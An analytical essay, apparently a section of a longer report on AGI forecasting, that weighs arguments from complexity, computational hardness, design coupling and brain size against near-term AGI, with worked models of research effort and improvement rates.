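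Saba (2022), a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, makes the same complaint but is friendlier to the book. Walid Saba thought the book might be the strongest case anyone had made against human-level AI, and he accepted that minds are beyond any known mathematics. But he pointed out that the mathematics they require may be undiscovered, and that engineers can build systems they cannot model. For example, a program in the language LISP can rewrite itself while running, and ordinary computers run such programs even though no general method predicts what they will do.

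The two reply to Rapaport that they never demanded perfection. They argue that human mathematical ability is too weak to model any complex system, even a parrot that solves a new problem while looking for food, and they suspect that this weakness has biological roots. Their reply makes the position harder to refute by appealing to approximation, but it also concedes a lot, because a limit on the equations people can find doesn't prove that no equations exist. It doesn't obviously limit training either, since training adjusts billions of numbers without anyone writing the model down. Learned weather forecasting is a fair test of whether the limit applies there.

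Simon also thinks, unlike Landgrebe and Smith, that software can be complex in their sense. While a network is being trained, its parameters change, it gets stuck in some regions of the possible settings and never visits others, and small differences can lead to different results. After training, a language model's attention heads let the context alter how it treats each word. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a computer can mimic some of the output of a complex system without being one. That may be right, but a forecaster who defines AGI by the work it does is asking about output. Landgrebe and Smith do predict that the output will fall short, for instance when a machine has to look after small children in a playground or reply wittily to a heckler. People can test those predictions without settling what a complex system is.

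### Designing the parts to get the whole

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore drew on the same science in 2007 to make a more modest argument. He thought that any intelligent system was probably complex, because every serious proposal for building one includes parts that depend on each other in nonlinear ways. If so, designers may find it virtually impossible to work out the whole system's behaviour from the rules they give its parts. He presented this as a risk that researchers were ignoring, not a certainty.

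The Game of Life, a simulation by the mathematician John Conway, shows how hard it can be to predict a system's behaviour from simple rules. Each square on a grid is either live or dead. At every step, a live square with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other square dies or stays dead. One arrangement of five live squares, the glider, moves diagonally across the grid forever. Another arrangement of five, the R-pentomino, spreads into scattered debris that takes 1,103 steps to settle down. Neither result is apparent from the rules, and people found both by running the game. Working backwards is harder still, because there is no formula for finding a starting pattern whose debris settles after exactly 2,000 steps.

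According to Loosemore, AI researchers had been trying to work backwards, designing a tidy mechanism that made sense to them, getting it to work on a narrow problem, and then trying to extend it. He imagined a nervous system made of units that compete, fall asleep and produce offspring. To an observer, 99 per cent of what the units do looks orderly, so an engineer builds a version without the odd remainder, and its intelligence collapses. The engineer cannot work out what to put back, because the missing mechanism has no visible relation to its effect on the whole system. In the worst case, the only way to find it is to try every possible mechanism, which could take practically forever. Loosemore thought that fifty years of disappointing AI research was just what one would expect if he were right.

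Loosemore went on to recommend a different method, which he expected to work fast, although his argument up to that point suggests that AGI would come very late. He proposed that researchers build many systems with different local mechanisms, run them all, and record how the mechanisms relate to overall performance. He advised them to begin close to the design of human cognition, since evolution had already done most of the searching. He wrote that the few earlier attempts at something similar had quickly produced impressive results.

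*Re: Loosemore's Proposal*, a message on an internet mailing list, quotes Loosemore on the software he wanted. It would let a person who was not an expert programmer produce 100 different designs for a cognitive system, feed them the same data, compare how they behaved, and move on to another 100 the following week. The message questions whether people could invent and enter complicated designs at anything like that rate. This is a good objection, because if a person has to think up each design, the speed of the experiments is limited by how quickly that person can do so.

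In a later article, *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, Loosemore (2011) argued that once an AGI could understand its own design, a rapid rise in machine intelligence would very likely follow. He did not address when the first AGI would arrive, but he said that advances in neighbouring fields were steadily reducing the effort needed to build one. He also described complexity as a source of "irreducible uncertainty" about how events would unfold. Loosemore thus treated complexity as a reason to change methods and to distrust confident predictions, but never as a reason to expect AGI to take a long time.

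His worry may apply less to present methods, because engineers mostly no longer think up the detailed mechanisms themselves. They choose an overall design and a goal, and training produces the mechanisms. The usual method, backpropagation, calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter the network's error on its task. This links each tiny part of the system to the performance of the whole, at least for small changes, without anyone having to derive the overall behaviour. For a network with a billion parameters, the calculation takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, while testing the parameters one by one would take a billion runs.

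This does not fully solve the problem, because people still make the early design decisions that Loosemore feared could trap researchers in a region of possible designs that contains no general intelligence. Training can improve a network only within the design they chose. But he was wrong, or at least too pessimistic, to suppose that the only way to find a mechanism whose purpose nobody can see is to check every candidate.

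### Uses that nobody can list

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base their argument on affordances, the possibilities for action that things offer to a creature. Organisms keep discovering new ones. The authors argue that nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, so these uses cannot be treated algorithmically, and a computer program cannot take advantage of new ones as an organism can. They conclude that "true AGI" is out of reach while AI research stays within its current algorithmic framework.

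The premise is plausible if we consider the uses of an umbrella. It keeps off the rain, but it can also hook keys from behind a radiator, hold a window open or, upside down, carry apples. Each use depends on some other object and on what the person wants, so new objects and new wants bring new uses. Nobody in 1900 could have listed knocking a drone out of a tree, because drones did not exist.

That does not establish that no program can find a new use, because a program can find things without having a list of them. Nobody can complete a list of the prime numbers, but a short program can find the next one by generating and testing candidates. Roli and his co-authors could fairly object that mathematicians have already defined what a prime is, whereas nothing fixes in advance what will count as a use.

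However, this difference matters less once the program works in language. With an alphabet of 30 characters, there are 30¹⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 characters, or roughly a 1 followed by 1,477 zeros. Among them is a description of every use of an umbrella that anyone will ever explain at that length, including uses that involve things nobody has invented yet. The possible descriptions are therefore fixed in advance, even if the possible uses are not. The hard part is picking a good description for the situation at hand, for instance by judging whether the handle will reach the keys and whether they will slip off. That takes knowledge of umbrellas, keys and radiators. The impossibility of listing every use doesn't settle how well a machine can acquire such knowledge. That question is still open, and the answer will come from giving machines unfamiliar objects and problems.

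Johannes Jaeger has since put more weight on agency. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) argues that living things manufacture themselves and can therefore set their own goals, and that this is a fundamental difference between them and algorithms. If only a creature with its own needs can have a use for something, then a program has no uses for anything, however clever its suggestions. But a person trying to get their keys out from behind a radiator already has the goal, and needs the machine only to suggest using an umbrella. Whether a machine is an agent in the biologist's sense is a serious question, but the answer doesn't affect when the machine could do people's cognitive work.

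A related disagreement concerns an organism's history. In *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter responds to the claim that a machine's actions do not come from the "historicity of internal organization". The commenter reads the phrase as an obscure name for memory, and points out that a language model has plenty of memory, both in the parameters it learned during training and in the text it is currently working on. This response is probably too quick, since a living body's history also shapes what it is made of. But Roli and his colleagues still need to explain what the body's history adds to the ability to find new uses.

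People who cite this argument in support of a late date for AGI sometimes move from the claim that nobody can list the uses of an object to the claim that nobody can list the mechanisms of the brain. Both claims may be true, but for different reasons. The uses of an umbrella are open-ended because the world keeps changing. The mechanisms in a brain at a given moment are parts of one finite organ, though a complete list might be very long and people might disagree about where one mechanism ends and the next begins. People use this finite organ to find new uses for things all their lives, just as a speaker with a limited vocabulary and grammar can produce endless sentences. The number of uses therefore doesn't indicate the number of mechanisms, and an argument about umbrellas cannot show that there is too much in the brain to rebuild.

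### Learning human behaviour from examples

The counter-claim relies on engineers being able to skip the list by training a network on examples, so a proof that such training cannot work would be a serious obstacle to it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They value computational models as hypotheses about the human mind but object to building human-like machines, which they call "makeism". According to a report in the Dutch online journal Neerlandistiek (2024), they show that, without additional assumptions about the class of models, learning a model of human cognition from example data, or even an approximation to one, is NP-hard.

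Roughly, a problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. A method is fast in this sense if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such methods exist for these problems. If a search takes twice as long with every extra bit of input, its running time eventually outgrows any fixed power of the input's size. At 100 bits, it takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

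Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, reproduces the formal statement. It concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she has time for. Each one pairs a situation s with a behaviour b that a person might show in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than a set length, that does something human-like a little more often than chance would. If B is the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would be human-like in situation s, the program must satisfy:

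Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, picking at random succeeds one time in a hundred, and A has to beat that by the margin ε. The margin can be tiny and may shrink as the situations get longer, so long as it shrinks no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of their length. Dr Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time. If the theorem applies to human behaviour, nobody can find even a very poor imitation of a person this way in a reasonable time.

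The proof connects Dr Ingenia's task with another, called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of zeros and ones, each labelled yes or no, and promises that either some short, efficient program gets every label right or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell which is true, and the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that it is intractable. Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method that worked on any source of examples. She could run it on the strings. If it produced a program that beat coin-tossing on fresh strings, a short program that gets every label right must exist. If it kept failing, there is no such program. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so no such learning method can exist.

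Van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem with examples drawn from human behaviour, but Michael Guerzhoy points out that their proof allows examples from any source a computer can sample efficiently. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, and computer scientists had known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned. It doesn't follow that no fast method can learn from human behaviour.

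Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to other problems. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels on the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection used in image recognition, and prove by the same steps that no network can learn to label them. Networks were doing so by 2012. Someone might reply that ImageNet could still be intractable and that the networks succeeded by luck, so he adds a simpler task, telling whether an image is on average brighter or darker than mid-grey. The same steps would "prove" that this is intractable too.

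His other main point, which helps explain why ImageNet is learnable, concerns inductive bias. Every learning method has such a bias, a built-in preference for some patterns over others. Take ten yes-or-no inputs, which can occur in 1,024 combinations, and a hidden rule that assigns yes or no to each combination. If every rule is equally likely, the right answers for 1,000 combinations give no information about the other 24. More than 16 million rules fit those 1,000 answers, and exactly half of them assign yes to any given unseen combination. But suppose the learner assumes that the answer simply copies or reverses one of the ten inputs. That leaves only 20 possible rules, and if the assumption is true, ten random examples will identify the right one more than 98 times in 100. The network that succeeded on ImageNet in 2012 had a bias suited to natural images. Human behaviour also has a great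 deal of structure for a bias to exploit, such as the rules of chess that a record of chess moves obeys.

Guerzhoy reports a partial answer from van Rooij and colleagues, who stress that the theorem covers only sources that a computer can sample efficiently. This excludes many of the wilder possibilities, but he replies that it still includes far too much. The output of a cryptographic hash function, which is designed to be impossible to work backwards from, is easy to sample and very hard to learn, and nobody has shown that ordinary human behaviour contains anything like it.

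A defender of the proof could argue that part of human behaviour may be as hard to learn as a cipher, since people can carry out algorithms, including ones for writing in code. Guerzhoy accepts that this could repair the proof but doubts that it would show much. People have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, and learning becomes easier if the paper is among the examples. If someone encrypts messages with a secret random key that is left out of the data, no method can predict the messages. No human colleague could predict them either, so a machine doesn't need to do so to match people.

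He also rejects the claim that Dr Ingenia's easy conditions make the theorem a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues made her job easier by giving her all the examples she wants and accepting a very poor imitation. But they may also have made it harder, because the proof requires her method to work on every source, and a real engineer only needs one that works on people.

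Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour can be learned. No AGI exists to demonstrate it, and he allows that the right biases may never be found. The remaining question is how much structure engineers have to build in before training can do the rest, which is very close to Kokotajlo's question about how much of evolution's "special sauce" an advanced AI needs. The theorem shows that some built-in structure is necessary, but not whether a general-purpose network already has enough.

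### What they would mean for the date

If Landgrebe and Smith's argument were sound, it would rule out AGI at every date, so a forecaster who thinks they may be right should lower the probability for every date by the same proportion. For example, someone who gives AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance by 2100, and then comes to think there is a one in ten chance that it is impossible, should move to 54 and 81 per cent. This raises the chance that AGI never happens, but if it does happen, it is no more likely than before to happen late.

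Rapaport thinks they have supported a weaker claim, that no present mathematics can model a brain. If that is true and AGI requires such a model, AGI would have to wait for a mathematical discovery, and no one knows how to predict when it would come.

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's conclusion would also mean "never", but only for machines that run algorithms. It leaves room for others, such as the neural organoids (programmable assemblies of living nerve cells) that Simon mentions in answer to Landgrebe and Smith. Anyone who accepted the argument from affordances would have to forecast progress in something like organoids, and past progress in software would be a poor guide.

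Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem is the only one of the four results that is directly about time, but it doesn't give a number of years. NP-hardness describes how the worst-case time grows as the problem gets bigger, and the time for a problem of one particular size could be anything from a second to longer than the age of the universe. If human behaviour were a worst case, and as large as it seems to be, learning it from examples alone would take far longer than any forecast covers. That would rule out this method, but it would not apply to a system whose designers had built in the right assumptions.

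Loosemore's argument implies that AGI would arrive late if researchers kept designing mechanisms by hand, and possibly quite early if they switched to large-scale experiment. It is the only one of the four arguments that could put the date after the mid-2040s without ruling AGI out, and only if researchers ignored his advice. A forecaster who believes that AGI is possible but will take until 2070 would have to base that date instead on an estimate of how much work the brain's mechanisms require and how fast engineers can do it.

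## Calculating how the number and coupling of mechanisms change the time needed

People who argue from dynamics that AGI is far off usually claim both that the brain has many mechanisms and that these mechanisms interact. If research effort keeps growing, a large number of mechanisms adds less time than one might expect. Tight coupling is a more serious obstacle, unless designers can divide the system into parts that hardly affect one another.

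### Many independent mechanisms

Suppose that the mechanisms do not interact, so engineers can find them in any order, and finding one makes no difference to the rest. The following calculation is the author's illustration, and its numbers are invented. There are N mechanisms to find. Engineers begin by finding r of them a year, and their effort grows continuously at a rate g, so after t years they are finding r·e^(gt) a year. Adding up the discoveries until they reach N gives the time needed:

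T = ln(1 + gN/r)/g

If engineers need to find 1,000 mechanisms and find ten a year, the work takes 100 years at constant effort. If their effort grows by 30 per cent a year, it takes about 11 years. Finding 10,000 mechanisms takes 1,000 years at constant effort, but about 19 years if effort grows at that rate. Because effort is greatest near the end, engineers find half of the 10,000 in about the last two and a half years.

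If effort grows at 30 per cent a year, making N ten times larger adds less than eight years, so not knowing N matters less than it does with constant effort. The earlier range of five to eighty years, for 50 to 800 missing mechanisms, shrinks to about three to eleven years. The growth rate matters more. At 5 per cent, 1,000 mechanisms take 36 years and 10,000 take 79.

This result depends on some generous assumptions. Economists have studied two of the ways in which they fail. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of AI that helps to improve AI, sets out an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

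dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas, L the number of researchers and δ the productivity of each. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as much, because they duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating ("stepping on toes"). The exponent β is greater than 0, which means later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones ("fishing out").

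The table shows what such effects do to the illustration. In every row but the first, effort grows at 30 per cent a year.

| Assumption | Years for 1,000 mechanisms | Years for 10,000 mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Constant effort | 100 | 1,000 |
| Growing effort, nothing else | 11 | 19 |
| Doubling effort raises output by only 41 per cent (λ = 0.5) | 18 | 33 |
| Effort stops growing at 20 times its starting level | 12 | 57 |
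| Each discovery adds 1 per cent of the starting difficulty to the next | 17 | 32 |
| Difficulty doubles with every 100 discoveries | 28 | 236 |

The last two rows both assume that mechanisms get harder to find, but the resulting times are very different. Growing effort soon outpaces difficulty that rises steadily, but if difficulty keeps doubling, effort has to keep doubling just to maintain the rate of discovery, and the time needed is again roughly proportional to the number of mechanisms. A limit on the growth of effort adds little time when there are 1,000 mechanisms but triples the time for 10,000, because effort would otherwise have grown to 301 times its starting level. Someone who believes that the number of mechanisms will make AGI slow to build therefore needs to argue that difficulty compounds or that effort will soon stop growing.

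Extra effort may not shorten work that has to be done in sequence. If 40 discoveries each require the result of the one before, and each needs a six-month experiment, they take 20 years however many people are working. This kind of limit is central to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which defines the generation time as the time needed for one round of the loop in which one AI system helps to produce the next. However large the improvement in each round, capability cannot approach infinity by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

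### When changing one part changes others

In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), McNerney, Farmer and colleagues modelled what happens when the parts do interact. They wanted to explain why the cost of many products falls by a similar percentage every time total production doubles. Typically, the 200th unit costs about 80 per cent as much as the 100th.

In their model, a technology has n components, which can be physical parts or steps in a process, and its cost is the sum of their costs. For example, one component might be the step of moving a box across a room, which a factory does first with a forklift and later with a conveyor belt. At each attempt to improve the technology, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for it and for those that depend on it, d components in all. The model keeps the new costs only if they add up to less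 than the old ones.

With d = 1, only the chosen component changes. Suppose its new cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten is an improvement, and an improvement halves the cost on average. At a cost of 0.05, only one attempt in twenty is an improvement, so progress slows as the cost falls.

With d = 5, the five new costs must add up to less than the five old ones. The chance that five random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than some total C is C⁵/120, provided C is no more than 1. If each component costs 0.1, the total is 0.5 and one attempt in 3,840 succeeds. If each costs 0.05, one attempt in 122,880 succeeds. Halving the costs therefore makes success 32 times rarer, compared with twice as rare for a single component. The factor is 2⁵ because all five new costs have to be low at the same time.

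McNerney and colleagues showed that, after many attempts m, cost follows a power law:

cost ∝ m^(−1/(γd*))

γ measures how hard it is to improve one component by itself, and it equals 1 in the examples above. d* is the design complexity, which equals d when every component affects equally many others. To halve the cost, the total number of attempts must grow by a factor of 2^(γd*). With γ = 1, that factor is 2 at d* = 1, 32 at d* = 5 and 1,024 at d* = 10. A team that has made 1,000 attempts would need to reach a total of 2,000, 32,000 or about a million, respectively.

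Growth in effort shortens the time needed here too. If the total number of attempts grows at 30 per cent a year, the time needed to halve the cost is γd* ln 2/0.3, which is about 2.3 years at d* = 1, 12 years at d* = 5 and 23 years at d* = 10. The delay from coupling is now proportional to d*, but it applies to every halving.

In this model, coupling matters more than the number of components, which does not appear in the exponent. A technology with more components improves more slowly at first, because each attempt affects a smaller share of the whole. Ten times as many components need roughly ten times as many attempts, which at 30 per cent growth means a one-time delay of at most eight years. Ten times as much coupling makes every halving take ten times as long.

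In real designs, some components affect more components than others do, so d* has to be calculated from each component's easiest improvement. A component can improve when engineers change it directly or when they change another component that affects it. The easiest of these changes is the one that involves the fewest components, and d* is the largest of these minimum numbers across the whole design. A component that affects nine others is therefore not a bottleneck if engineers can also improve it through a change that involves only two components.

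The number of bottlenecks also affects how steadily a technology improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated a seven-component design in which one component was much harder to improve than the rest. That component came to account for most of the total cost. Because successful changes to it were rare but large, the total cost stayed nearly flat for long periods and then fell sharply. A long stall in such a technology is therefore weak evidence that the next improvement is far away.

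### Testing the model on real technologies

The power law has the same shape as many historical cost records, and McNerney and colleagues fitted it to the records for coal plants, ethanol, solar cells and transistors. The typical 20 per cent fall in cost per doubling corresponds to γd* = 3. But other models also produce power laws, and γ is hard to measure separately from d*. The prediction that technologies with more coupling improve more slowly is more telling. McNerney and colleagues proposed testing it with design structure matrices, tables that record which components of a product affect which others, but they didn't carry out the test.

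Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the prediction using patents instead of matrices. Engineers usually compile a matrix through long interviews, and Basnet and Magee could find only one for a technology whose rate of improvement they knew. After reading 60 patents closely, they chose six words, including "prevent", "undesirable" and "overcome", that inventors use when a change in one part causes trouble in another. They then counted these words in patents from 27 technologies, whose performance had been improving by 3 to 65 per cent a year.

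Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, and a correlation that strong would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). An earlier version of the paper, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016), reports that aircraft patents had the highest count and CT scanner patents the lowest. It also reports that the correlation was always between 0.41 and 0.81 in a check on 20 random groups of 14 technologies. This check is weaker than it looks because any two groups of 14 drawn from the same 27 technologies must overlap.

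A correlation of 0.56 means the word count accounts for about 31 per cent of the variation in rates. Basnet and Magee expected other factors to matter, especially how performance changes with an artifact's size, and they acknowledged that six words give only a rough estimate of coupling. The correlation could also arise because inventors in difficult fields write more about failures and disadvantages, whether or not the parts of their inventions are tightly coupled. The study is reasonable evidence that coupling slows improvement, but it doesn't provide a value of d* for any technology, let alone for a mind.

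### How well the model fits AI

McNerney and colleagues assumed that every attempt is random and ignores earlier attempts. They pointed out that an intelligent designer should do better by using science, engineering and past designs. The difference is especially large in AI. A neural network's parameters are heavily coupled, but engineers adjust them by backpropagation instead of drawing new values at random, so the penalty of 2^(γd*) doesn't apply to them in this form. It applies better to the choices that people still make by trial and error, such as the network's overall design, training data and training method, where changing one can spoil the settings of the others.

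Cost is also an awkward measure of progress towards AGI. The model requires a quantity that adds up across components and can keep falling towards zero. General intelligence is not obviously a sum of separate abilities, and a system that lacks one essential ability may fail at a whole job. Error rates on a set of tasks fit the model better, but halving the average error does not halve the distance to AGI in any clear sense.

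The value of d* also depends on how finely someone divides a system. McNerney and colleagues noted that a matrix of a car's main systems and a matrix of its individual parts will generally give different design complexities. Counting depth cues raised the same difficulty. Also, d* describes the particular design that engineers are trying to improve, so a very high d* for the brain's mechanisms would apply to AI only if engineers had to copy the brain's design.

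### Why modules help

Engineers can also change the design to reduce the coupling. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, explained why this matters so much. He is not the Simon who reviewed Landgrebe and Smith.

Simon described two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers call often, and when a watchmaker answers the phone, whatever he has not finished falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as one piece, so he has to start again after every call. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few minutes' work per call. If the chance of a call is one in a hundred each time a part is added, Hora completes nine out of ten of the assemblies he starts, while Tempus completes 44 in a million. Simon estimated that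 Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Counting every part that each man fits gives a figure closer to 2,000.

Simon's second example, a safe, is closer to McNerney and colleagues' model. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. If it opens only when all ten are right, a burglar has to try about fifty billion billion combinations on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries. The clicks remove the coupling between the dials without changing their number, because the burglar can tell that one dial is right while the other nine are still wrong.

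Backpropagation provides something like these clicks, because it computes how to adjust each parameter even while the rest of the network is still poor. Unlike the correct setting of a dial, though, the best value of a parameter can change as the other parameters change.

Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are strong and those between its parts are weak but not negligible. He gave the example of a well-insulated building whose rooms contain cubicles with thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Each room behaves almost independently over a short period, but over a long one it is affected only by the average temperature of its neighbours. One thermometer per room is then enough to predict how the building's temperatures will change.

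One team can therefore work on the inside of a module without knowing the details of the others, provided that the module's overall effect on them stays the same. If engineers reorganise a design so that a typical change involves two components instead of ten, halving the cost in McNerney and colleagues' model with γ = 1 takes four times as many attempts instead of 1,024 times as many. With attempts growing at 30 per cent a year, that takes less than five years instead of 23.

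Basnet and Magee report an argument by the engineer Daniel Whitney that physics makes some technologies harder to divide into modules than others. Machines that handle a lot of power need closely matched parts, and they produce side effects, such as heat, on a scale similar to that power. Microchips carry information at very low power, so designers can isolate their parts. AI systems run on microchips, which removes some physical reasons for coupling, but that does not show that the abilities of a mind can be separated.

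Simon's theory gives some reason to expect that a mind's mechanisms can be separated. He argued that complex systems evolve much faster when there are stable intermediate forms, so those found in nature should mostly be hierarchies of parts. But he warned against applying the numbers in his watchmaker parable literally to biology, and he noted that nerve cells allow strong, specific interactions over long distances. Churchland and colleagues described hollow masks, where recognising a face seems to change its perceived depth, as we would expect if the brain's modules influence one another. A nearly decomposable system can also contain a part that interacts strongly with most of the others. Simon observed that most prices in an economy depend mainly on a few others, but household consumption is strongly linked to almost every industry. If memory or attention plays a similar role in a mind,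 engineers might be able to separate most mechanisms and still be held up by that one.

### Does difficulty grow faster than intelligence?

So far we have treated the target as fixed. In his essay *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears* (about 2014), the science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argued that the difficulty of designing a mind rises faster than its intelligence. He compared the problem to computational chemistry, which is still hard although computing power per dollar has grown trillions of times since the 1950s. Exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few electrons, and even the fastest approximate methods take four times as long when the problem doubles in size.

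Naam calculated that if designing intelligence is like this, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. The next gain would be 19 per cent. Expressed as a multiple, each gain is the square root of the one before (2, 1.41, 1.19 and so on). The gains after the initial doubling approach 2 when multiplied together, so the AI's descendants would never be more than twice as intelligent as it was.

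Naam was arguing against a sudden explosion of intelligence after AGI arrives. He believed people can build digital minds, though he expected it to be harder than many forecasters thought. His claim about difficulty could also apply to the work that leads up to AGI, but the effort for that work comes from outside the AI and can grow. If the effort required rises with the square of intelligence, and the effort available grows at 30 per cent a year, intelligence doubles every 4.6 years. If the effort required instead doubles with every fixed step in intelligence, the same growth in effort raises intelligence by the same amount each year.

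In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern likewise objected that Naam's calculation holds resources fixed, while a capable agent can obtain more computers and more time. He also argued that a problem's difficulty in theory is a poor guide to its difficulty in practice. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of an intractable problem, yet by 2007 programs had found a route through 1,904,711 places that was at most 0.05 per cent longer than the shortest possible. Gwern added that larger brains are still useful despite diminishing returns. A human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat and is surely not 113 times as good at everything, but the difference was enough for people to take over the planet.

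Gwern objected that the designer could simply copy itself, but this applies only to an earlier version of Naam's essay, in which the new AI was 70 per cent as intelligent as its designer. In Naam's later figures, each new AI is better than the last. Gwern's objection about fixed resources still stands, but it depends on resources continuing to grow fast enough, and he did not estimate how long they would.

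Naam's best real example is Intel, which used tens of thousands of people and a vast number of processors to design better processors. This feedback produced steady doublings rather than an explosion. That is some evidence against a sudden takeoff, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI is far away, because decades of steady doubling would be fast progress by most standards.

In *the singularity is still closer than it appears*, another reply to Naam, Hertling (2014) compared the question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several poorly known factors. The comparison also fits the models of coupling, because their results depend on d*, whose value for AI is poorly known. With attempts growing at 30 per cent a year and γ = 1, a tenfold improvement takes about eight years if d* is 1 and 77 years if d* is 10. Neither Naam nor Gwern measured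 anything that would show which value is closer to the truth for AI.

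## How many mechanisms neuroscience has found in the brain

Neuroscientists have counted the brain's cells, genes and connections, but nobody has counted its mechanisms, and it is not obvious what such a count should include. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies the brain for AI safety, gives the example of thirty neurons wired to send a wave of activity around a loop forever. Biologists call such circuits central pattern generators, and animals use them for rhythmic movements such as walking. An engineer who needs the same rhythm can write one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ). A count of mechanisms could therefore include this circuit as a single entry, as an engineer would, or list its neurons, their connections and the channels in their membranes separately, as a biologist might.

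### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who had also founded a brain research institute, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that the biologist's list grows as people learn more. Their essay in MIT Technology Review, *The Singularity Isn't Near*, responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that machines would far surpass human intelligence by 2045.

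AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) breaks Allen and Greaves's essay into steps. They argued that human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware, and that people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

They called the main obstacle to understanding the brain the "complexity brake". Kling's *The Complexity Brake* quotes them contrasting the brain with a computer's memory, which repeats the same kind of transistor billions of times. They wrote that evolution and environmental factors have individually refined every circuit in the brain, so researchers find more variation the closer they look. They also conceded, as The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) reports, that the increase in complexity will end one day, because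 the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws.

How much the brake slows progress therefore depends on how fast the difficulty rises. Growing research effort soon outpaces difficulty that rises steadily, but not difficulty that keeps doubling. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) had already suggested the second pattern, with each one per cent of progress ten times harder than the last. The post calls these figures symbolic; taken literally, ten such steps would multiply the effort ten billion times. It contrasts the brain with the human genome project, where the last tenth of the work was as hard as the first.

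The post's example of a technology with diminishing returns is speech recognition, whose accuracy had stopped improving quickly. But slow progress with one method turned out to be a poor predictor of what another would achieve. Within a few years, engineers cut error rates sharply by training neural networks on large collections of recordings, without first working out how the brain understands speech.

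Neither Allen nor Kurzweil measured how quickly people were learning about the brain. AI Impacts points out that Allen's qualitative claims that progress is slow and there is far to go do not show whether we will reach a particular point by a particular date. The biologist PZ Myers had similarly complained a year earlier that Kurzweil gave no baseline for how much people knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how quickly they were learning it.

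Some of Kurzweil's sympathisers argued that the complexity brake could be avoided altogether. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replied that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves's answer was that a scan shows the parts of a brain, but a working model also needs to include each part's behaviour. Researchers are now using simulations based on connectomes, the maps of neurons and their connections, to test how much of that behaviour they need to know.

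### What fits in a genome

Kurzweil's own reply, published in the same magazine a week after the essay, was that evolution could not have designed every circuit individually. Evolution passes on its designs through the genome, and the genome is too small to contain so many. He had been making this argument for years. A press account from 2010, quoted by Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, gives the steps:

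- The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounds this up to 800 million.
- Much of the genome is repetitive, so a compression program could reduce it to about 50 million bytes.
- About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
- At 25 bytes a line, this is equivalent to a million lines of code.

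These figures are rough. In Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT* and *THE INTELLIGENT UNIVERSE*, Kurzweil had put the compressed genome at 23 million bytes, less than half his later figure. But an error of that size makes little difference to his case against Allen and Greaves. He puts the number of connections in the brain at 100 trillion, and 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, or one bit for every 500,000 connections. Evolution can't have specified each circuit in detail with so little information. Experience can make circuits differ, as Allen and Greaves also said, but a system that learns makes those changes itself.

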